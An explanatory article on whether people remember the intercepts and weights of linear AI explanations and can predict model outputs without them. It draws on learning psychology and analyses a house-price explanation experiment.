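# Do people remember what an explanation of an AI model taught them? Recall of its factors and prediction of new cases

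## What an explanation gives a reader to remember, and how memory for it is tested

Explainable AI tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to the people who use them. An explanation is often a short list of numbers stating how much each input contributes to the output, such as how many dollars each bathroom or year of age contributes to a house's predicted price. The list can help people while it is on the screen, but much of its potential use comes later, when they face a new case without it. An estate agent who has worked with a pricing model for a month, for example, should have some idea what price it will give the next house and where its prices tend to be odd. Researchers have tested whether people remember this kind of knowledge from explanations by asking them to state the numbers and to predict the model's outputs for cases that haven't been explained to them.

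### A linear explanation and its parts

A linear explanation multiplies each input value by a number of its own, adds up the products, and adds one constant:

output = intercept + (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + …

The constant is the intercept and the multipliers are the weights. Both count as factors, since a reader could try to remember either.

Bo, Hao and Lim (2024), in *Incremental XAI*, explained house prices in King County, Washington, in this way. One of their screens has a small old house with 1¾ bathrooms, 1,500 square feet of living area, 66 years of age and a construction grade of 6, the lowest on a scale that went up to 13. The weight for bathrooms is $16,000, so the bathrooms contribute $28,000. Living area contributes $96,000, age $160,000, and grade, at $120,000 a step, $720,000. That is already about a million dollars for a modest house, and the intercept of −$697,000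 brings the total down to $314,000. (The screen rounded the numbers on display but not the ones behind them, which is why the parts add up to slightly less.)

The formula's constant, minus $697,000, makes no sense as a house price because it is what the formula gives for a house with zero in every row, including grade, and no such house exists. Bo and colleagues labelled it "adjustment". In *Transferable XAI*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2026) judged that lay users would find the intercept confusing whether it was described, as it usually is, as an arbitrary adjustment or as the output when every value is zero. To avoid this, they measured each value from the average. A patient's age, for example, is then given as ten years above average instead of 60. The weights stay the same, but the constant becomes the explanation's output for the average patient.

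The AI model that priced the houses was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees and is far too large to read. Bo and colleagues fitted the linear formula to the forest's prices, not to the prices at which houses sold, so the formula is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates a complex one. For the small old house, the forest's price was $336,000, which is $22,000 more than the surrogate's. The tutorial for participants used the names "AI System" for the forest and "AI Explainer" for the surrogate, and included a warning that the second might not replicate the first exactly. Some people in the preliminary interviews may still have confused the two. Somebody who remembers every factor perfectly can still only reproduce the surrogate's prices, including any errors it makes in imitating the forest. How closely the surrogate's output matches the model's is called its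 faithfulness.

### How many numbers there are to keep

A single formula for every house is easy to remember but not very faithful. Most of the variety among linear explanations comes from attempts to make them more faithful by adding numbers. The table below shows how the four types that Bo and colleagues compared differ, where n is the number of factors in one formula (five in the house example, counting four weights and the intercept). The last column gives the average distance between the surrogate's price and the forest's.

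| Type | What the reader sees | Numbers to keep | Here | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | one set of factors for all cases | n | 5 | $68,000 |
| Local | a fresh set for every case | n for every case | 5 per house | $32,000 |
| Subglobal | a separate set for each of k groups | kn | 10 | $49,000 |
| Incremental | base factors, plus changes for the smaller group | at most kn | 8 | $54,000 |

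For the Local type, Bo and colleagues used LIME, a popular method that fits a linear formula to cases resembling the one in question. Its formulas are accurate for those cases but can look very strange. For the same small old house, the Local explanation had an intercept of +$396,000 and gave grade a weight of −$7,100, so that better construction lowers the price. Its total was still within 0.1% of the forest's prediction. A different kind of house would have its own five numbers, which need not resemble these.

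A Subglobal explanation divides the houses at 2,500 square feet of living area and gives a separate formula for each group. A bathroom is worth $16,000 in the smaller houses and $57,000 in the larger ones. The smaller houses are the typical cases because they are the majority. The two formulas are independent, so the reader has ten numbers to learn, and knowing the first five doesn't help with the rest. The Incremental explanation uses the same dividing line but presents the formula for larger houses as a set of changes to the one for smaller houses, with a penalty in training that pushes the changes towards zero. On the tutorial screens, the weights for bathrooms and grade stay the same and only living area (+$120,000 per thousand square feet), age (+$760 a year) and the intercept (−$371,000) change, so the reader has eight numbers to learn.

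These counts only roughly measure how much a reader has to remember. They leave out the dividing line, another number the reader needs in order to know which of the two sets of factors to use. They also treat −$697,000 and $16,000 as equally hard to remember. An Incremental explanation leaves less to remember but adds a step to the arithmetic, since a reader pricing a large house has to add $95,000 and $120,000 before multiplying. One participant in the preliminary interviews found it logical but "more time-consuming" for that reason.

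For that house, which had a forest price of $336,000, the weight on grade was $120,000 in the Subglobal explanation, $140,000 in the Incremental and −$7,100 in the Local. The forest therefore has no weight of its own for grade that a person could remember rightly or wrongly. Factors belong to a particular surrogate, and a test of memory for them must specify which one. People who had seen only Local explanations had never seen a general set of factors, so they had to infer one when Bo and colleagues asked for it.

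### Three things a test can measure

The most direct test is factor recall, in which the explanation is removed and the person types in the intercept and weights. Bo and colleagues scored the answers by their absolute distance from the true values, in dollars. Wang and colleagues scored the distance as a percentage of the true value. Dollar distance emphasizes errors on the intercept because it is the largest number, while a percentage can turn a small slip on a tiny weight into a very large error. Factor recall can also measure more than memory. In the house-price study, participants could enter the values of any house and see the result their factors gave, so someone who had forgotten a weight could search for a plausible one.

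In the other tests, participants predict the model's output for a given case, which is called forward simulation. The prediction is aided if they can see the explanation for that case and unaided if they can't. Bo and colleagues collected both kinds for each of 30 houses. On the first page, the participant saw only the house and estimated the price. The second page added the factors and the surrogate's calculation, and the participant estimated again. The third page showed the forest's actual price. They called success on the first page "sustained understanding" and success on the second "supported understanding".

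Other authors are less careful to mark the difference, and the shared name causes trouble. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines forward simulation as predicting an output from an input and its explanation, which is the aided form. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used the same name for a test in which people first studied explained examples and then predicted new ones with no explanation in sight. A result on "forward simulation" therefore means little for memory until one has checked what was on the screen. (Counterfactual simulation, in which a person picks a change to the case that would alter the output, is a different task again.)

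Success at one of the three does not carry over to the others, as aided prediction shows. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, had people predict which of two labels a model would give to a case. One group learned with an explanation that had a coloured bar for each attribute, its length and colour showing how far the attribute pushed towards either label. On a forest-cover task, this group was right 94.7 per cent of the time with the bars in view and 56.6 per cent without them, where guessing would score 50. A person can get the answer to every case by adding up the bars, without remembering anything about the model. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, withheld explanations at test to prevent this.

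People can also predict unaided without remembering the factors. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting the outputs of models of wine quality and mushroom edibility. Some tried to do the sum from memory, and one of them felt that the explanation made no difference because "I can remember the whole thing anyway". Others used only the signs, reasoning that width counts against, height counts in favour, and this mushroom is very wide, so it is probably Type 1. Someone reasoning this way would score badly on factor recall but could still be right about most mushrooms, at least when the question has only two answers. Signs are less useful for predicting prices, because knowing that a higher grade raises the price is not enough to work out whether a house costs $400,000 or $600,000.

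A person may also remember all five factors but be unable to multiply and add them in their head. One of the same students, with the weights on the screen, found that "the exact math involved is too complicated for me" whenever the total was close to the boundary between the labels. Even perfect arithmetic only gives the surrogate's output, which for a Global explanation of house prices differs from the forest's price by $68,000 on average. This is why Bo and colleagues also asked participants to estimate the surrogate's price separately from the forest's. An error in the surrogate's price suggests a problem with memory or arithmetic, while an error in the forest's price alone may come from the surrogate's inaccuracy.

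### How wrong factors can give a right answer

There is a further reason why recall and prediction come apart, and a little arithmetic brings it out. Suppose an explanation has a single attribute and the true rule is

price = −$700,000 + $150,000 × grade.

A reader comes away with something simpler, $0 + $50,000 × grade. Both factors are badly wrong. The predictions look like this:

| Grade | True rule | Remembered rule | Reader's error |
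|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 too high |
| 7 | $350,000 | $350,000 | none |
| 8 | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 too low |
| 9 | $650,000 | $450,000 | $200,000 too low |
| 11 | $950,000 | $550,000 | $400,000 too low |

If most houses are grade 7, this reader will seem to know the model well, because the errors in the reader's intercept and weight cancel at that grade. The total error is the error in the intercept plus the error in the weight times the grade, here $700,000 − $100,000 × grade, so its size grows by $100,000 with each grade above or below 7. With several attributes, the sum has a term for each weight, and the terms can cancel at many combinations of values.

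A second reader remembers −$600,000 + $150,000 × grade. This reader has the weight exactly right and the intercept nearly right, and would score higher than the first on any test of factor recall. But the second reader's predictions are off by $100,000 at every grade, while the first reader's are exact at grade 7, off by $100,000 at grade 8, and off by $400,000 at grade 11. An experiment that tested prediction only on typical houses would therefore rank the first reader higher, even though the second remembers the model better.

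This pattern may be general, because people who adjust their guesses to the prices they see tend to get their rule right where most of those prices lie, even if it is wrong elsewhere. Scores for unaided prediction on typical cases therefore probably overstate what people know. To find out what they do know, a study has to include atypical cases and score them separately.

The example also shows a weakness in factor recall as a measure. How well people seem to remember the intercept depends on which grade the designers of the explanation chose as zero. If the rules are written in the style of Wang and colleagues, with grades measured from an average of 7, the true rule becomes $350,000 + $150,000 for each grade above average, and the first reader's rule becomes $350,000 + $50,000 for each grade above average. The reader now has one of the two factors right, although all of the reader's predictions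 are the same as before.

### The need for a group that gets only feedback

In most of these experiments, participants see the model's actual output after each guess. This keeps them attentive and lets them correct themselves, but it also lets them learn about the model without using the explanation. In the one-attribute example, someone who ignores the explanation and notes only that grade 7 was priced at $350,000 and grade 8 at $500,000 can work out the whole model, because the difference between the two prices is the weight, and working back from either gives the intercept. If the model were exactly linear, five suitably varied houses would be enough to work out four weights and an intercept, and participants in the house-price study saw thirty. Nobody does this algebra in their head, but getting a rough sense of prices takes much less work.

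People sometimes ignore explanations. In the interviews for *CoAX*, one participant first used the importance scores (bars without a direction) but stopped because predictions based on them "sometimes … was wrong anyway". Bin Rawshan and colleagues also fitted models of reasoning to the answers of 335 online participants. In between 22 and 35 per cent of the sessions that showed importance scores, the best fit was a strategy that does not use them.

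To measure what an explanation taught people, a study needs a control group that sees the same cases and feedback but no explanation. The explanation's effect is how much better the other groups do than this one. *CoAX* included such a group. On a task of predicting the output of a model of people's income, participants who had trained with the signed bars were right 79.7 per cent of the time once the bars were removed, against 68.4 per cent for the group with feedback alone, but the difference was not significant in the paper's own test. On the forest-cover task, the group with feedback alone scored 58.0 per cent, slightly above the 56.6 per cent of those who had trained with the bars. The paper describes a significant lasting benefit of explanations as the general trend, while noting that the pattern varies by dataset. Its tables show a significant benefit in one of the six comparisons,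 where participants who had trained with importance scores on wine quality scored 69.1 per cent against 61.3 for feedback alone. The control group was also not perfectly matched, because in training it made one guess at each case and the groups with explanations made two.

Arora and colleagues used the same kind of control in a study of a model that classifies hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People who had seen the weights of a linear model during training later predicted the model's outputs with 54.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 53.1 per cent for people who had seen only its outputs. The explanation therefore added almost nothing to their accuracy.

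Without such a group, the same results can support opposite interpretations. In *Rules or Weights?*, participants who had learned from weights predicted about as well without them as with them. This may mean that people internalise weights easily, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest, but the design cannot rule out that participants ignored the weights and relied on the feedback throughout.

The house-price study has the same gap, because every group received some type of explanation along with the forest's prices. Comparisons between the types are sound, since the feedback was equal for all groups, but we don't know how much any type improved on no explanation. Wang and colleagues did include a "None" condition, in which participants got no explanation for the second of two related models. But those participants had already studied an explanation of the first, and some said they reused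 its factors for the second.

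## What research on human learning and memory predicts

Psychologists were studying how people learn from cases and feedback long before anyone explained an AI model. For each case in their experiments, participants see a few attributes of something, guess a number or a label, and then learn the right answer. Feedback-only groups in studies of explanations do much the same, so the results indicate what people learn from the cases themselves and what is left for an explanation to add. The evidence is indirect because most participants in the earlier experiments had to discover the rule, while people reading an explanation can see it on the screen.

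### Factors or remembered cases

People can become good at such a task in two ways. They can work out how much each attribute counts and add up the amounts, which psychologists call cue abstraction, a cue being any attribute that helps with the judgment. Or they can use exemplar memory, remembering earlier cases and giving an answer close to those of the most similar ones, like an estate agent who thinks "this is like the one on the corner, which went for $400,000." Both can produce good predictions, but only cue abstraction leaves the person with factors to recall.

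Juslin, Olsson and Olsson (2002), in *Cue Abstraction and Exemplars in Multiple-Cue Judgment*, designed a task to tell the two apart. They invented a poisonous "Death Bug" whose subspecies differ in leg length, nose length, spots and the pattern on their rear. Each of these cues (C₁ to C₄) has the value 0 or 1, and the poison in parts per million is

poison = 50 + 4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄

This formula has the same form as the one for house prices, with an intercept of 50 and four weights, but the students never saw it. They saw 11 of the 16 possible bugs, 20 times each, and got feedback after every guess. Then they judged all 16 without feedback. The five new bugs included the most and the least poisonous.

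Leaving the extreme bugs out of training matters because exemplar memory can't produce estimates that high or low. In the exemplar model that Juslin and colleagues used, the estimate is an average of the remembered amounts of poison, weighted by each remembered bug's similarity to the new one. Similarity starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor below 1 for every cue on which the two bugs differ. If that factor is 0.1 for every cue, then for one of the two training sets the model gives 57.3 for the most poisonous bug, whose true value is 60. It gives a higher estimate, 58.3, for the second most poisonous bug, which the students had seen and whose true value is 59. No choice of similarities can raise the estimate for the most poisonous bug above 59, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Someone who knew the cue weights could add them up to get the correct value, 60.

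The cue-abstraction model best fitted 13 of the 32 students who learned from exact amounts, and the exemplar model best fitted 11. Neither fitted the other eight well. Another 32 students learned only whether each bug was harmless or dangerous, and the exemplar model was clearly better for this group. Signs of exemplar memory appeared in 81 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent of those who learned amounts, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .06). *Exemplar effects in categorization and multiple-cue judgment* (2003), a later paper by the same researchers, reported a similar shift across three experiments.

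The likely reason is that exact amounts carry more information than labels. People can work out the weights from exact amounts for a few suitable bugs, as they can from house prices, but they can't work them out exactly from labels, even after seeing all 16 bugs. People who get only labels therefore have little choice but to remember cases. If this holds for AI models, people should learn more about a model's factors from its house prices than from its labels for mushrooms or hotel reviews.

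An explanation might change that by giving people weights they could not learn from labels alone. If so, it should make the most difference to memory when the model outputs labels. The hotel-review study offers little support for this, since seeing the weights barely improved people's predictions.

People who know a rule may still judge new cases by their resemblance to cases they remember. The psychologist Lee Brooks and colleagues found this effect even in people who had a perfect rule available. Thibaut and Gelaes (2006), in *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*, suspected two confounds in that work, and when they controlled for both, the effect did not appear. It returned in their second experiment, where the new items looked more like the old ones. A reader who remembers the factors may therefore still estimate a house's price from the most similar house they remember,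 at least when the two are very similar.

If the students had trained on all 16 bugs, the two models would have made nearly identical predictions, and a linear formula would have fitted both. So even when a linear formula fits a person's predictions well, that person may not have the formula in mind.

### Predicting beyond the familiar range

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) tested how people predict cases outside the range they were trained on. They asked 108 students to predict how much arousal a dose of an unknown substance would cause. Doses could range from 0 to 100, but the 200 training trials used only doses between 30 and 70. For a third of the students the rule was a straight line, arousal = 30 + 2.2 × dose, and for the rest it was an exponential curve or an arch. By the end of training, the average error was 2.4 points on a scale of 250. It was only slightly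 higher, at 3.2, on new doses between 30 and 70.

On doses outside that range, the students gave answers far beyond any they had learned, and in roughly the right direction. Memory of the learned examples alone can't produce such answers. But the students who had learned the straight line guessed too low at both ends. Anyone who had stored an intercept of 30 and a weight of 2.2 would have been as accurate at a dose of 90 as at 50.

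DeLosh and colleagues proposed that people store cases and draw a line through them only when they need one. To answer for a new dose, they retrieve the nearest dose they remember, work out the slope from its neighbours, and extend it:

answer = remembered answer + slope × (new dose − remembered dose)

Suppose a student remembers that a dose of 60 gave 162 and a dose of 70 gave 184. Extending that line, which has a slope of 2.2, gives the correct answer of 250 for a dose of 100. If the student misremembers the second answer as 180, the slope falls to 1.8 and the answer for 100 falls to 234. An error of 4 at the edge of the familiar range becomes an error of 16 further out. Such errors are likely because doses at the edge have neighbours on only one side, so people learn them less well.

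On this account, a person can predict unfamiliar cases reasonably well without remembering any factor's weight. If asked for a weight, they would have to work it out on the spot from remembered cases. The recall test in the house-price study would make this easier, because it let participants try out their factors on any house they liked.

People also differ in whether they extrapolate at all. Among the 36 students who learned the arch, 29 extrapolated at both ends, five at one end only, and two at neither. For doses outside the familiar range, those two repeated answers they had learned in training. They had not differed noticeably from the other students in training or on new doses within that range.

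McDaniel, Cahill and colleagues (2014), in *Individual differences in learning and transfer*, called the two types rule learners and exemplar learners. They found that the tendency carried over to other tasks, and that people with more working memory were more likely to be rule learners. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, checked this by giving 96 people five learning tasks and three tests of working memory online. The tendency was again somewhat consistent across tasks, but it had no relation to working memory (a correlation of 0.03). In the task most like predicting prices, which had a V-shaped rule, 43 of the 71 people they analysed were exemplar learners, a far larger share than among the Purdue students of 1997.

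The other 28 had learned a rule, but 12 of them had learned the wrong one, a zigzag that turned every 20 units. It fitted the training cases exactly as well as the V did, so more feedback from the same range would not have corrected them, but seeing the formula would have. An explanation's advantage over feedback should therefore be clearest when people predict cases outside the range they have practised on, and an experiment that tests only cases within that range could miss the benefit.

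Herzog and Goldwater also asked people to state the rules. In one task, participants sorted made-up words such as "lonsink" into plants and animals, and the last letter determined the category. Only 22 of the 80 people who had learned to sort the words could state this rule, although it is far simpler than five factors. On a task with pairs of shapes, 60 per cent could state the rule at least partly. Of 44 people they asked about their approach to the shapes, 17 had looked for a rule and failed to find one. An explanation would give such people the rule without a search.

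If explanations don't turn everyone into a rule learner, average scores for factor recall will be hard to interpret. An average error of $50,000 on a weight could mean that everybody half-remembers it, or that some people know it exactly and others are guessing. Herzog and Goldwater describe a similar difference in university courses in which the two types did equally well on exam questions about familiar material, but rule learners did better when they had to apply it to something new.

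The order of cases may also matter, but only for some people. In an earlier experiment by Goldwater's group, rule learners found a rule about spatial relations when cases from the same category tended to appear in a row, but relied on surface features when the categories alternated. Exemplar learners relied on surface features in both orders. If an explanation has separate factors for small and large houses, this suggests that showing the small houses together would help people who look for factors and make no difference to other people.

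### Exact numbers and their gist

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed fuzzy-trace theory. As *Transfer in Learning New Vocabulary* summarises it, people form a verbatim memory of specific details, such as the exact words or numbers, and a gist memory of the essential meaning. According to the theory, verbatim memories fade sooner, and people rely on gist when they apply what they have learned to something new.

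If a model's weight for construction grade is $120,000 per step, the verbatim trace is that number and the gist is something like "better construction adds a lot". The theory therefore predicts that people will later remember whether each attribute raises or lowers the price and roughly which attributes matter most, but not the amounts.

"Which attributes matter most" can refer to their weights or to their contributions to the price, however. Ranked by weight for the small old house described earlier, the attributes are grade ($120,000 a step), living area (about $64,000 per thousand square feet), bathrooms ($16,000 each) and age (about $2,400 a year). Ranked by contribution to the price of that house, age moves up to second place, because the house is 66 years old. The weights also depend on the units. If the screen gave living area per square foot, its weight would be about $64, the smallest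 of all. Two people could both remember the gist correctly and still rank the attributes differently, depending on which column they had read.

Fuzzy-trace theory suggests that people will forget the intercept first, because −$697,000 has no obvious meaning for them to remember as gist. Measuring each value from the average, as Wang and colleagues did, would give the constant a gist, such as "about half a million".

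Factor recall is usually scored by its distance from the true weights, which is poorly suited to detecting gist. Suppose the true weights are $16,000 for bathrooms and $120,000 for grade. A reader who answers $50,000 for bathrooms and $60,000 for grade is off by $34,000 and $60,000. A reader who reverses those answers is off by $44,000 and $70,000. The scores are similar, but only the first reader remembers that grade counts for more. A test of fuzzy-trace theory on explanations therefore has to score direction and order separately from distance.

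Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on this kind of psychology to separate two goals that people often confuse. The report defines explanation as the ability to describe accurately the mechanism that led to an output, and interpretation as the ability to relate the output to the system's purpose and the user's own goals. A list of weights helps with explanation. Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, have since set out to measure the two separately with psychometric tests. If they are right to separate them, a user could fail a test of factor recall and still remember what they needed, such as that a price is unusually high because of the building's quality. Remembering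 this gist is enough to notice a suspicious valuation, but not to reproduce a valuation.

### Cases that break the rule

Evidence is mixed on whether people remember atypical cases well. The evidence that they do comes mostly from category learning. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed that people form a simple rule and then memorise the occasional exceptions to it. Palmeri and Nosofsky (1995) tested this idea and found that people recognised the exceptions they had studied better than the items that followed the rule. Sakamoto and Love (2004) also found this advantage, and it was larger when the exception broke a more frequent pattern.

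A later paper, *Peculiarity doesn't trump ordinarity*, found that people remembered exceptions no better than regular items, and that both children and adults remembered the features of the regular items better. The paper suggests that people may remember exceptions better only when they have to memorise them whole to learn them.

*Recognition of Exceptions and Rule-Consistent Items in the Function Learning Domain* (DeLosh, 1999) used numbers, so it is the closest of these studies to house prices. Thirty-five students learned the effects of 12 doses of a drug. Ten of the dose–effect pairs followed the line effect = 200 − 1.7 × dose, and two were off it by 42 points. Over six rounds of testing, the average error was 15 points for the pairs on the line and 28 for the exceptions. A second group learned the same two exceptions among random pairs and did slightly better on them, with an average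 error of 25, so the rule seems to have made the exceptions harder to learn.

At the end, the students had to say whether they had seen particular pairs before:

| Pair on the screen | "Yes, I saw it" |
|---|---|
| Studied, on the line | 89% |
| Studied, exception | 59% |
| New, an exception's dose with the effect the line would give | 59% |
| New, off the line | 17% |

Although the students had seen each exception a dozen times, they were just as likely to "recognise" a pair they had never seen, in which the rule's answer had replaced the real one. In the last round they were also more accurate on doses outside the studied range (an error of 12) than on the two exceptions (19). The five students who did not extrapolate made only slightly larger errors on the exceptions than on the other pairs, and recognised both about equally often. People who learn the rule seem to do worse on its exceptions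 as a result, while people who memorise cases have less trouble with exceptions but can't predict cases beyond those they have seen.

Lack of practice on the individual pairs can't explain the difference, because each exception appeared as often as each regular pair. In a study of house prices, practice would also matter, since people generally remember better what they have used more often. If most of the houses are small, people use the factors for small houses more often and should remember them better.

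Interference from the rule and lack of practice would both worsen memory for atypical cases, but they would produce different errors. In the Subglobal explanation, a bathroom is worth $16,000 in a small house and $57,000 in a large one. If the rule for small houses interferes, people will remember the value for large houses as too close to $16,000. If the problem is only lack of practice, their answers should scatter more widely, without leaning towards $16,000. Interference would be less of a problem with an Incremental explanation, because the weights for bathrooms and grade are the same in both groups, so carrying them over causes no error.

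The exception advantage found in category learning doesn't simply carry over to the factors for large houses. People can recognize an item in front of them by its familiarity, but to recall a factor they must produce a number without a prompt. More importantly, an exception in those studies is a single item, while the large houses are a group with its own formula. A person may vividly remember that a particular mansion had a surprising price without being able to say how much a bathroom adds to the price of mansions. Special memory for exceptions could reasonably help people remember which houses are unusual, and so perhaps the dividing line at 2,500 square feet.

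### Explaining the cases to oneself

People who try to explain what they are learning often learn it better, even if nobody tells them whether their explanation is right. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) had participants study eight robots of two types. Body shape was an obvious difference that matched the type of six robots, while foot shape was a subtler difference that matched all eight. Some participants explained why each robot might belong to its type, and others described the robot. Those who explained were more likely to discover the foot pattern, but those who described remembered more details of the robots. In two further experiments, people who explained also discovered the pattern more often than people who thought aloud or studied freely. Williams and Lombrozo concluded that explaining makes people look for a pattern that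 covers as many cases as possible.

That habit can slow learning when the pattern has exceptions. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder had people learn to classify vehicles in one experiment and to predict people's behaviour in another. When a pattern held for most items but not all, participants who explained learned more slowly than those who thought aloud, because they kept applying the pattern where it failed.

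Someone who reads an explanation of an AI model is given the pattern and may never ask why a house got its price. But some studies ask participants for their reasoning, and some people will look for reasons unprompted. Both groups should remember the factors for typical houses better and individual houses worse.

Whether explaining helps with the large houses depends on how the reader thinks of them. If the reader sees them as exceptions to the formula for small houses, explaining should make the reader overextend that formula. If the reader learns the dividing line, explaining should help, because "small houses work like this, and above 2,500 square feet these three factors change" is a pattern that covers every case, like the shape of the robots' feet. This is a reason to expect more from an Incremental explanation than its smaller number of factors would suggest, provided that people learn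 where the line is.

### Where the predictions conflict

The theories differ most clearly on atypical cases. The table below shows what each would predict if a person studied the Subglobal explanation and later had to recall that a bathroom in a large house is worth $57,000.

| If this account is right | The answer should be |
|---|---|
| The typical rule interferes with exceptions | too low, pulled towards $16,000 |
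| People remember what they practise | more scattered than for small houses, with no pull towards $16,000 |
| Exceptions have a special place in memory | close to $57,000, if the advantage extends to factors at all |
| Gist outlasts exact numbers | wrong in amount, but higher than for a small house |
| People remember cases, not factors | a figure worked out from whichever large houses come to mind |

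Four of these five accounts allow large errors, so we can't tell which is right from the average size of the errors. Telling them apart requires looking at the direction of the errors, or comparing the same person's answers for small and large houses.

The theories also differ on whether accurate recall and good prediction should go together. If people abstract factors, those who recall them accurately should also predict well without the explanation, apart from arithmetic errors. If people rely on remembered cases, someone could predict well for ordinary houses but state the factors badly, and an explanation might improve their recall without changing their predictions for such houses. The difference in predictions would then appear only for houses unlike any they had seen.

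## An experiment on house prices: recalling intercepts and weights for typical and atypical cases

Bo and colleagues appear to have been the first to ask people directly for the factors of an AI explanation, and they asked about small and large houses separately. People did better on several measures when their explanation gave separate factors for large houses. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to memory, because the groups had seen different factors but answered the same questions about them.

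### How the changes are fitted

An Incremental explanation starts from a linear model tree, an algorithm that divides the data and fits a linear formula to each part. It tries every possible dividing line on every attribute, fits a separate formula to the houses on each side, and keeps the line that gives the smallest total error against the forest's prices. Bo and colleagues allowed only one split, which fell at 2,500 square feet of living area.

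The two formulas from this tree make up the Subglobal explanation. For the Incremental explanation, Bo and colleagues kept the same dividing line but fitted the factors again to minimise a different quantity:

loss = Σ (surrogate's price − forest's price)² + λ Σ |change|

The first sum runs over the houses and the second over the five changes, one for each weight and one for the intercept. The number λ sets how much accuracy the algorithm gives up to make the changes smaller.

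A penalty on absolute size, known as an L1 penalty, can make a change exactly zero. Suppose that the best-fitting change to some weight is d, and that using a different change, Δ, adds a(Δ − d)² to the squared error. The algorithm then minimises

a(Δ − d)² + λ|Δ|

If d is positive, the minimum is at Δ = d − λ/(2a), or at zero if that value is negative. With a = 1 and λ = 4, a change of 3 shrinks to 1, and a change of 1.5 shrinks to zero. A penalty on the square of the change would shrink them to 0.6 and 0.3, so the reader would still have two numbers to learn.

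Bo and colleagues wanted most of the changes to disappear, but in the explanation that participants saw, only two of the five did. The tutorial showed these numbers for a house of 3,100 square feet with 2½ bathrooms:

| | Base factor | Change | Contribution to the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | $25,000 | 0 | $64,000 |
| Living area (per thousand sq ft) | $95,000 | +$120,000 | $660,000 |
| Grade | $140,000 | 0 | $960,000 |
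| Age (per year) | $3,100 | +$760 | $120,000 |
| Intercept | −$917,000 | −$371,000 | −$1,290,000 |

The surrogate's price was $511,000, which was 5.2 per cent above the forest's.

The change for age is tiny, yet it remained in the explanation. This may be because the penalty in the formula depends on the size of a change in dollars, so a change of $760 adds very little to the penalty, even though it adds $38,000 to the price of a fifty-year-old house. For a reader, however, $760 is one more number to remember, just like $120,000.

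The two big changes also nearly cancel in this example. The extra $120,000 per thousand square feet adds $372,000 to the price, and the change to the intercept subtracts $371,000. A participant who forgot all three changes and used the base factors would price this house only about $24,000 below the surrogate. The same participant would be more than $337,000 too low for a house of 5,900 square feet, and up to $71,000 too high for one just above the dividing line. A good prediction for a large house is therefore weak evidence that a participant remembers the changes, unless the house is very large.

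The base factors are also different from the Subglobal factors for small houses, since a weight with no change has to serve both groups. The $25,000 for a bathroom, for example, is a compromise between the two Subglobal weights of $16,000 and $57,000. Such compromises make the Incremental explanation slightly less faithful. The table shows the average distance between the surrogate's price and the forest's for each group of houses:

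| Explanation | Small houses | Large houses |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $54,300 | $107,000 |
| Subglobal | $35,100 | $85,100 |
| Incremental | $41,300 | $87,700 |
| Local | $26,900 | $47,000 |

The Incremental explanation is less accurate than the Subglobal one, by $6,200 on small houses and $2,600 on large ones. All four types of explanation are much less faithful for large houses, which matters when comparing people's errors on the two groups.

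### What the participants did

Bo and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Everyone began with a tutorial on the Global explanation, and then learned to read the type of explanation assigned to them. They had to answer screening questions, such as which number was the weight for bathrooms and which of the two sets of factors applied to a house of 3,100 square feet. 160 people passed and 336 failed, so the results come from the third of recruits who could read such a table reliably. People in general would probably remember less.

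The screening may also have made the groups unequal. The questions for the Subglobal and Incremental explanations also covered the dividing line, which the Global explanation doesn't have. If this made them harder, the people who passed them may have been better with numbers than those who passed the Global version. The paper gives only the total number of failures, so readers can't check this.

Each participant worked through 30 houses with a single type of explanation, using the three pages described earlier. On the first page, which hid the factors, they could type their own into the empty table, which then calculated a price. For the first five houses, they had to name the two most influential attributes and enter their weights. They therefore knew that the factors mattered and had practised recalling some of them, so the recall test at the end can't have surprised them much.

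That test had three parts, in which participants gave the factors for all houses, for houses under 2,500 square feet, and for houses of 2,500 square feet or more. The table was again interactive. The whole session took a median of 96 minutes, and participants earned £9 plus a bonus that was mostly for predictions within 10 per cent of the right answer.

Participants didn't need to remember the dividing line because it appeared in the recall test's questions and, in the Incremental condition, also remained in a column heading on the page that hid the factors. The study therefore tested whether people knew the factors for large houses when they could see what counted as large.

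### Recall of the factors

For most factors, recall did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. Bo and colleagues had expected the Global group to recall best, because it had the fewest numbers to learn, followed by Incremental, Subglobal and Local. The notable exception was the intercept, on which the Incremental group's answers were closer to the truth than those of the Global and Local groups by $456,000 (95 per cent confidence interval ± $185,000). The Incremental group was also slightly better than the Subglobal group, but not significantly.

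The difference is too large to be a fluke of looking at many factors, since its p-value is below .0001 and there are only fifteen comparisons for each pair of groups (five factors in three parts). But the intercept is an odd basis for a claim about memorable explanations, because remembering that it is −$917,000 doesn't tell a user how bathrooms or age affect the model's predictions.

A difference might appear in the intercept alone because participants can adjust the intercept to make up for errors in the weights. Suppose a participant with the Subglobal explanation remembers the weight for grade as $100,000 instead of $120,000. Their predicted price for every grade 7 house is then $140,000 too low. If they notice this while trying out numbers in the table, the easiest correction is to raise the intercept from −$697,000 to −$557,000, which turns a $20,000 error on one weight into a $140,000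 error on the intercept. Errors on other weights affect the intercept in the same way, so small differences between groups on several weights could add up to one large difference on the intercept.

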